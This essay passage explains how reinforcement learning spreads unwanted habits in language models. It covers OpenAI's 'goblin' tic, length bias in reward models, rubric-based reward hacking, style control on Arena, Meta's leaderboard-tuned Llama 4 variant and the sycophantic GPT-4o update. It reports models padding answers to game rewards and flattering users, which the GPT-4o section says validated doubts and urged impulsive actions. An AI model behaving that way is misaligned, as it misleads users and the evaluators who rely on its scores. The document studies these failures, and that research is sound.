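Biologists use similar formulas, called replicator equations. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) derives the standard one from a population whose members imitate success. In this equation, a type's share grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. With two types and a fixed difference in payoff, the log odds of one type change at a constant rate. In Reflection's version, that rate also depends on p(1 − p), which is small for rare behaviours because training can reinforce a behaviour only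 when the policy produces it.

This makes a behaviour's starting frequency far more important. Under the standard equation, a behaviour that begins in 1% of answers takes about twice as long to reach 50% as one that begins in 10%. Under Reflection's equation, it takes about eight times as long if the advantage stays the same throughout. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a similar pattern as "rich-get-richer".

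Reflection can measure p and g from a few dozen groups of scored answers before reinforcement learning begins. It fitted κη on one completed run and reused the value for others. The company then tested a related equation that predicts how much each component of the reward will rise in training. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the starting model's best score in several attempts.

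Those 318 runs tested predictions about reward rather than particular behaviours. Reflection reports that the equation also correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, but gives no accuracy figure across runs. It used these forecasts to help choose filters and changes to the reward that reduced unnecessary markdown formatting and heavily templated answers.

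If p is zero, a behaviour cannot spread under either equation. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) likewise notes that in the standard equation, a strategy that is absent at the start remains absent. Reflection had a similar problem when it wanted Beam to admit to not knowing an answer. The starting model rarely did so, which left almost nothing to reward. The company therefore first trained the model on examples in which about two thirds of the answers were abstentions.

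Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) also find that the starting model matters, concluding in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours that models learned in pretraining. But in the toy model used in *Physics of RL*, even a very rare habit of reasoning about how to obtain reward can come to dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough. This is presumably because such reasoning earns reward on all the tasks, while more specialised habits don't.

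*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework that divides up the change differently. It aims to measure each of the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait directly.

### ChatGPT's goblins

The best-documented case of such a habit in a widely used product is ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the company to check those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use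 of "gremlin" by 52%. Most of these mentions were in metaphors, and the company did not find them especially alarming at the time.

The creatures became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found them mostly in answers to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", in which the model was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

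The instructions might explain some of this, since a model told to be playful is more likely to mention goblins. To find out whether training also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. It did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

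The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model mentioned goblins without them too. OpenAI tracked both settings during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. This is consistent with goblins being concentrated in the Nerdy personality. For example, if mentions rose from 2% to 8% of answers with the instructions and from 0.02% to 0.08% without them, they would quadruple in both settings but remain a hundred times as common with the instructions.

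The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers reuse some of the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. A tic that reward has made common will appear in those examples, and a model trained on them becomes more likely to produce it. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins.

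OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. It had already begun training GPT-5.5, however. Employees who tested that model in Codex noticed the goblins at once, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality as an option, yet it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

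OpenAI's account is unusually detailed for a company describing its own mistake, but it leaves out much of what an outsider would need to check it. OpenAI does not state how common the words were before they rose by 175% and 52%, how many answers it counted or how many datasets it audited. It reports that the reward favoured creature words in three quarters of the datasets but not by how much, and a tiny preference would be a weaker explanation than a large one.

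The account also includes no test in which OpenAI repeated a training run without the Nerdy reward and counted the goblin mentions. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 when the company retired the personality, but they would have fallen even if the reward had done nothing, because the Nerdy instructions that encouraged them were gone. Their return in GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the habit had become part of the model, but it doesn't show how much came from rewards in that model's own training and how much from the goblins in its fine-tuning data.

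### Did the reward pay for it?

The reward in the simulation with 512 prompts contained no mistake, so nobody could have found out why the trait spread by looking for one. The goblins did come from a mistake in the reward. OpenAI wanted playfulness, but it writes that it had "unknowingly" given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

OpenAI's comparison of answers does not fully establish this. If the reward had depended only on wit, and witty answers happened to contain more goblins, answers with goblins would still have scored higher on average, as answers with the useless trait did in the simulation. OpenAI's description of the loop begins this way, with a reward for playful style and a tic that appears in some of the rewarded examples.

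A direct test would be to replace "goblin" with a duller word in one answer, change nothing else and score it again. If the score drops, the word itself was raising it. OpenAI does not report having tried this test, which uses the same idea as lengthening a widowbird's tail with glued feathers. A direct reward for the word still seems the more likely explanation, because a goblin in a metaphor is playful, and a judge of playfulness would have reason to credit it.

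The widowbird is an awkward example of hitchhiking, although Soubki and colleagues use it as one. Females responded to the lengthened tail itself, so the tail was closer to ChatGPT's goblins, which were rewarded directly, than to a fox's floppy ears, which came with selection for tameness.

If mentioning goblins raised the reward, then in biological terms they were a sensory trap, like padding. A pure hitchhiker spreads without influencing the evaluator, so it is neither a signal nor a trap, although an evaluator may later learn to use it as a cue.

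A developer who finds that a reward favors goblins can remove that reward, as OpenAI did. A hitchhiking trait has no reward of its own to remove, because it spreads by accompanying success in the training data. Soubki and colleagues suggest penalizing the trait. Their hint experiment points to another option, which is to change the training questions so that the trait no longer accompanies success. Under the same reward, the model almost always copied hints that were fairly accurate and never copied hints that were no better than chance. Changing the questions works only if the developer knows which trait to look for, so the researchers recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training instead of only testing the finished model.

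### How far training resembles evolution

The Price equation applies exactly to training because it requires only a collection of things with traits and a change in how common those things are. Replicator equations assume more, but they don't need genes either. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* uses one to model political behaviour that spreads when people copy whoever is doing well. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* derives the biologists' equations from reinforcement learning in the special case where the learners forget nothing and learn equally fast.

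The closest parallel is breeding rather than evolution in the wild, because developers choose what to reward. Like Belyaev, they may also get traits they did not choose.

The likeness weakens when it comes to what carries the traits. Foxes are separate animals, and a fox that leaves many offspring does not alter the ears of its neighbour's cubs. A language model's answers all come from one network, and an update that makes one answer more probable changes parameters that the others depend on too. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) includes this in its equation for how training changes the probability of an answer i. Leaving out random variation and a correction factor, and writing P for probability, it is

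ΔP(i) = η · P(i) · Σⱼ P(j) · K(i, j) · A(j)

Here η is the learning rate, A(j) is the advantage of another answer j, and K(i, j) measures how strongly an update on j also affects i. The two answers can belong to different prompts. If K is large, an answer can become more probable without ever being rewarded.

This plausibly explains why the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Reflection's forecasting equation leaves this effect out because it has no term for K. The Nerdy reward did not apply in ordinary conversations. If no other reward favoured goblins there, their selective advantage was zero, and the equation would have predicted that they'd stay as rare as they were. To forecast a habit in one setting, a developer may therefore have to measure its advantage in every setting used in training.

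Shared parameters also weaken the rule that a behaviour absent from the policy stays absent. Rewarding some answers can make similar ones likely, even if the policy has never written them. In the hint experiment, Soubki and colleagues worded the test hints differently from all the training hints. The models followed them anyway, so they had learned something more general than a response to particular sentences.

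The Price equation treats answers as the population that training selects from, but answers don't reproduce, because the network writes each one afresh. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) prefers to describe models in terms of internal computations that influence what they do and that gain or lose influence through selection. In the hint experiment, one such computation might be "choose the option that the user named". Selection among computations would more easily explain why a habit learned on one set of prompts shows up on another. However, researchers can count answers directly, but they have to find the computations first.

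Fine-tuning on a model's own answers is closer to inheritance, because text written by one model helps to form the next. Unlike with genes, people can read and filter this text before passing it on, but they need to know which words to look for. When OpenAI searched further, it found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

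## Length: from sign of effort to padding

Padding is harder to spot than an out-of-place mention of goblins. Few answers have reason to mention goblins, but every answer has a length, and the longer of two answers is often better.

### Why longer answers often win

Short texts are more common among the rejected answers than the preferred ones in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models judge long texts. The paper notes that fuller answers often contain more useful information.

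Still, the preference for length in training data is usually modest. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the preferred answer was the longer one in three public datasets. It was longer 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where annotators compared answers to general questions, and 59.6% in Stack, which uses votes on answers to technical questions. The figure was 63.1% in RLCD, where a language model wrote the preferred answers when prompted to be helpful and the rejected ones when prompted to be unhelpful. In a widely used dataset from Anthropic, preferred answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026).

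Length was a weak cue for annotators, but reward models fitted to their choices relied on it much more. When Singhal and colleagues scored sets of eight answers to the same question with the WebGPT reward model, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72. The model gave nearly equal scores to the two answers in most training pairs. In the pairs where it scored one answer much higher, annotators had mostly preferred the longer answer. When it gave a much higher score to the answer annotators had rejected, that answer was nearly always the longer one. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call verbosity a "survivor feature", one that still affects the score after training has combined many different preferences into a single number.

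### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues studied what a policy gains from training against such reward models. They started from versions of LLaMA-7B, a small model even then, that had been trained to imitate example answers. They fitted a reward model to each of the three datasets and trained a policy against it. Answers became longer on all three datasets, and their length more than doubled on WebGPT.

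To isolate the effect of length, the researchers grouped answers by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and compared each group's average reward before and after training. Answers in a group are about equally long, so a gain within it can't come from length. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so about 98% of the gain came from longer answers. This estimate is fragile because few WebGPT answers were equally long before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers shorter, 15% of the gain was not due to length.

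The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

Here len(y) is the length of the answer and L is a target length. The reward is highest when the answer's length equals L and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. Language models standing in for human annotators compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
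|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after ordinary training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length alone did about as well as training on a reward model. This does not seem to be simply because the judges favoured long answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer texts than length training did, but these won only about half their comparisons (last row). Removing the KL penalty from length training also made answers longer on those two datasets and lowered the win rates to 53% and 51%.

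Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy could lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive. If so, a reward for length alone partly trained the policy to add detail. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the reward models did little beyond rewarding length than that the extra length was worthless.

Changing the data helped in one case. The researchers removed pairs of answers from Stack until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The policy trained with this balanced data wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and the judges preferred its answers to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. Balancing the data in the same way left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD it hardly reduced the correlation with length.

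### What newer reward models do with length

Later researchers have changed length directly, as Andersson did with widowbirds' tails. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model make answers more verbose, then rewrite the verbose versions back. Both answers in each pair had therefore been rewritten, a control like Andersson's reglued tails. The reward models and AI judges in the study chose the verbose version 60.1% of the time.

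Rewriting text is less precise than gluing feathers, though. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the short answer lists benefits of exercise, while the verbose one also mentions jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day. Some of the preference may be for this extra information. The researchers also had people judge the same pairs, and the AI judges disagreed with them especially often on length.

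Maths questions allow a cleaner test, because a solution can get wordier without becoming more correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) paired wrong answers averaging 184 words with correct answers of similar length, then with wordier versions of the same correct answers, averaging 477 words. A reward model with no length bias would pick the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. All five reward models in the study failed this test, but in different directions. An older model did no better than chance when the two answers were similar in length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was wordier. Several newer models chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordier.

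Developers had trained these newer models on data selected to remove the preference for verbosity. These evaluators have begun to adapt to padding, but they can now overlook answers whose length reflects real effort, just as a female splitfin that tries to ignore imitation larvae can miss real ones.

This adaptation has not stopped answers from growing. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Written working can improve accuracy, so evaluators' preferences may not be the reason reasoning models' output grows faster. A link between length and reward is easier to see when researchers track a single model through training.

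### Rubrics that reward content for being there

Rubrics are an attempt to make explicit the reasons that a reward model's score leaves out. Someone writes a list of criteria for each question and gives each a weight, and a language model called a verifier checks which ones an answer meets. When all the weights are positive, the reward is

R = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

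In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions. They sorted nearly 13,000 criteria by what the verifier has to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

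Adding a paragraph can satisfy more of the content criteria and risks little on the others. During training on the medical questions, the model's average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of content criteria it met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers to questions from HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also grew from an average of 2,067 characters to 3,444.

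Three leading models then compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The verifier was accurate, so better checking of the criteria would not have solved the problem.

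The judges' instructions explain part of this reversal. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges working without a rubric to rate conciseness and to put a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of errors, which tends to rise with length even if the error rate stays the same. Among answers to the same question, those that met more content criteria contained more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims. Much of the added text was therefore real content, even though the judges thought it made the answers worse.

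The study has no run that gives errors more weight, so it can't confirm that the imbalance caused the growth. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal and lists other researchers' attempts to make rubrics harder to exploit. One method drops criteria at random during training, and another withholds credit for a criterion until the answer meets that criterion's prerequisites.

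### Scoring the steps of a solution

Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the final answer. They can catch errors in solutions that still reach the right answer, and developers also use them to choose among several attempts. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened reasoning steps by repeating or rewording them without changing the logic, and the longer versions consistently received higher scores.

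This bias affects which solution gets chosen. Zheng and colleagues generated 16 solutions to each maths problem and had a step-scoring model pick one. Subtracting a simple length penalty from the scores made the chosen solutions about 10% shorter but barely changed accuracy, from 57.9% to 58.2%. A correction that also estimated the effect of wordy style made them 41% shorter and raised accuracy to 61.5%. They warn that a simple length penalty may remove useful steps along with redundant ones. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues found in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that using such a penalty in training made a model overconfident.

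A general-purpose model grading the same kind of work can have the opposite bias. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini underestimated how often steps were correct by 7 to 10 percentage points for steps of up to 200 characters and by about 30 points for longer ones. Long steps tend to come late in a solution, where GPT-5-mini was harsher anyway, so length may not account for the whole difference. A developer would have to measure the direction of the bias before correcting it, since a length penalty would make this grader worse.

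### Length-controlled win rates

Length can distort rankings of finished models as well as training. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and a model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked it to be concise, and its win rate fell to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, the win rate rose to 64.3%.

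Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψγ

θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. Δ is how much longer its answer is, s is the standard deviation of that difference across questions, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The function tanh levels off, so each additional paragraph matters less than the one before. The last term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After the fit, Dubois and colleagues set Δ to zero and calculate the win rate again.

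Take an invented model whose answers are as long as the baseline's on half the questions and 400 characters longer on the other half, which makes s equal to 200. It wins 45% of the comparisons at equal length and 65% of the others, for an overall win rate of 55%. Leaving out the last term, the regression gives

θ = ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.20

φ = (ln(0.65/0.35) − θ) / tanh(400/200) ≈ 0.82/0.96 ≈ 0.85

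Setting Δ to zero gives a z of −0.20 and a win rate of 45%, so the model now ranks below the baseline it had appeared to beat.

On the real benchmark, the concise and detailed prompts scored 22.9% and 64.3% before the correction, and 41.9% and 51.6% after it. One version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places, while the models that fell furthest were open models trained with RLHF. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models, this improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

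A developer can game this method by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters and leaving its good ones alone. Short answers then nearly always lose, and the regression attributes those losses to length rather than to the model. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how large φ could become reduced the inflated rate to 12.2%.

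A deeper problem is the assumption that a difference due to length is undeserved. In the invented example, the model might have written its longer answers to questions that needed more explanation, and might have earned its 65% there. The regression would still remove the advantage, because it doesn't measure whether the extra text was useful.

### Padding and elaboration

If length can carry content, suppressing it everywhere removes information. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) sorted each model's answers to questions about images into fifths by length. When a model received all the evidence at once, accuracy rose from 55.8% in the shortest fifth to 58.9% in the middle one, then fell to 40.8% in the longest. When the evidence arrived over several turns, accuracy was highest in the shortest fifth and fell as answers got longer. Harder questions may draw longer answers, so these figures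 don't show that cutting the longest answers would improve them, but they are a reason not to apply one length rule to all questions.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) separated padding from elaboration by controlling what the extra text in GPT-4's answers contained, with GPT-4 also acting as the judge. An answer pasted three times lost to the original more often than it won, and answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. But when GPT-4 was asked to cover the relevant points comprehensively, its detailed answers beat the originals, which in turn beat concise ones.

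The padding in these tests was crude, and nothing limits a policy to forms that a judge can recognise. The fluent rewrites by Bharadwaj and colleagues usually won, and step-scoring models gave higher scores even to reworded steps that added nothing. Padding is less useful when the reward depends on something that irrelevant text cannot supply. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) scores an answer by how well a model can reconstruct the question from it, and reports no growth in length during training. However, restating the question is a common kind of padding, and it should make this reconstruction easier.

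Hu and colleagues propose a simpler way to check rankings, by comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. Padding then puts an answer at a disadvantage, because a competing answer can use the same space for content. They applied the check to models before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The gains from this training were larger in the ordinary comparison than at matched lengths, so part of the apparent benefit came from length.

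Comparing answers of equal length shows which one uses its space better, but two padded answers can still tie. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger et al., 2026) therefore measures length against the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. Its 304 prompts include requests for the capital of Australia or a single line of code. Across 76 chatbots, the typical number of unnecessary characters varied about tenfold. The method depends on people agreeing about the shortest sufficient answer, so Borisov and colleagues revised or removed prompts on which they couldn't agree. This excludes most questions where a reader might want an explanation, and padding is hardest to tell from elaboration in answers to those questions.

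## Users as evaluators: formatting on a leaderboard and flattery in ChatGPT

The person who asked a question is often the best judge of whether a long explanation was worth reading. Developers therefore collect users' judgements, for example through public votes between competing answers and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. But users rarely check every claim either, and a model optimized for their approval can exploit whatever they respond to.

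### How votes become a ranking

The best-known public vote began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one and then learns their names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking.

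Arena turns the votes into scores with the same formula that reward models use, except that each score, β, rates a whole model instead of a single answer. Arena then finds the scores that best predict all the votes and ranks the models by score. A vote for a correct answer counts the same as a vote for a wrong answer that looked better.

### Style control

In August 2024, the research group that ran the site, LMSYS, wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low, when many people's experience suggested otherwise. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes its answer, which was to add four features of style to the regression:

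log odds that A wins = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z's compare the two answers' lengths and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each z is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of the counts, then rescaled. Before rescaling, lengths of 500 and 520 tokens give 0.02, while lengths of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33. Each γ measures how much its feature helps an answer win, and β becomes the model's strength with style held equal. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval work similarly, but they correct an AI judge's verdicts instead of human votes.

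| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If each feature was rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its equally strong rival wins about 56% of the time, compared with 51% for an answer with one standard deviation more lists. Lists seem to matter much more when the regression leaves out length, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

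These effects on a single vote are modest, but the top models had such similar scores that small corrections changed their ranks. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

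LMSYS's own figures show that Llama 3.1 405B kept the same rank across all prompts and rose one place on hard ones, although LMSYS wrote that it rose "substantially". Formatting mattered more for some models than its small coefficients suggest. Correcting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, and correcting for both length and formatting moved it to 10th.

Like AlpacaEval's correction, style control can discount votes that a longer answer deserved. LMSYS gave the example of reasoning questions, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. It said it hoped to run randomised trials to settle such cases.

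In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also tested tone and emojis. A Google model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. In a regression that included length and formatting, a very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a neutral one −0.026, while the number of emojis made almost no difference (−0.004).

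Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. LMArena's examples suggest that voters may have been reacting to correctness, which the table of tones doesn't separate from tone. In LMArena's example of a very negative answer, the model bluntly rejects a nonsensical question about transporting Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. The example of a merely negative answer is a condescending, wrong solution to a riddle.

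The coefficient for length was 0.238 in that analysis, close to the 0.249 of eight months earlier. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* also found that style effects stayed fairly stable over time. So voters, unlike some newer reward models, showed little sign of adapting to padded answers. Either they had not noticed the padding or they liked longer answers for their own sake.

The style-controlled ranking is now the default view for text, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the correction. The right correction seems to depend on the task, since Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search ranking went back to the formula without style control by default because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena began correcting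 for two further biases in votes from ongoing chats, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier replies. Its ranking of AI agents, launched that June, relies less on votes and more on behaviour, such as whether users download the files an agent makes.

Other leaderboards have adopted the idea. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that corrects for an answer's length, its formatting and how long it takes to load.

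### From a preference for formatting to a habit

Voters' preferences can also enter training, because developers use votes like Arena's to fit reward models. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) traced format preferences through this process with the models of the time. In nearly 50,000 Arena votes, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. People also tended to prefer answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. As a judge, GPT-4 usually showed the same preferences more strongly, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not.

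For each feature, the researchers made 200 pairs by taking answers with that feature and removing it. An unbiased judge should choose each version about half the time. With ties counted as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, with emojis in 87% and with lists in 76%. Removing bold leaves every word in place, so it is a cleaner test of bias than making an answer longer. Removing a link is a less clean test, since the link might have been useful.

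Zhang and colleagues then measured how much biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They started with a public set of comparisons and removed every example that contained bold text or lists. A reward model trained on the rest showed almost no preference for lists, choosing them 51% of the time, and a slight preference for bold, at 57.5%. Next they added pairs in which the two answers differed only in format and the formatted one won. Adding list pairs equal to just 0.14% of the data raised the preference for lists to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. Adding bold pairs equal to 0.7% of the data raised the preference for bold to 88%.

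Such a small amount probably worked because the rest of the data had no formatted answers left to counteract it, and only format could explain the choices in the added pairs. Ordinary comparisons are messier, so the same number of careless labels may do less harm there.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues trained policies against these reward models. A small open model, Llama 3 8B, wrote five answers to each prompt. The reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy learned from those pairs. Training made bold text and lists more common with every reward model, including the one trained on the filtered data.

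The effect was stronger when the reward model scored new answers from the policy as it trained. After one round on 20,000 prompts, a policy used about as much formatting as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single batch, and further rounds increased the formatting. Each round gives the policy another chance to learn what scores well, and adding a list is easier than improving the content.

### Llama 4 Maverick

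A developer can also tune a model for the leaderboard. In its April 2025 announcement of the Llama 4 models, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Meta credited "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena. The version that people could download was different.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, and often contained emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. AiNews reported that it finished below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

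LMArena said that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and had optimised this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". But the leaderboard gave no indication that the score did not apply to the model readers could download.

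Style explains at least part of the experimental model's success, because it was one of the models that dropped when LMArena corrected for formatting and tone. It is unclear how much style contributed, because Meta did not publish what else it had changed, and the two versions may also have differed in substance.

The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, is stricter and limits the ranking to publicly available models. A developer that wants a score on the public board just before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

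Developers may still test several unreleased variants in private and then decide which to release. This amounts to best-of-n sampling of whole models instead of answers, with voters as the reward model. Arena marks the released variant's score as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the release. Those votes will correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because voters liked the variant's style, since the new voters will probably like it too.

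### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it. The update caused the model to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is more detailed and describes the harm more seriously. Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

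OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

This can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. In an example with invented numbers, a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main reward but 0.5 higher on users' clicks. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery changes the total by −0.24 + 0.10 = −0.14, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the change is −0.18 + 0.20 = +0.02, so training slowly makes flattery more common.

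OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It has not published the weights or a training run without the new reward, so the clicks are a plausible but unproven cause.

According to OpenAI's account of its review before launch, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. Despite the testers' unease, the company launched the model because users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

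Trials like this one measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between two answers, and how much people use the model. Because the new reward also included such clicks, the trial partly measured the same proxy the model was trained on, and a model that had learned to win clicks by flattery could be expected to do well. The testers instead judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave, which discourage sycophancy. Their judgement was vague, but it was closer to an independent check.

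The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

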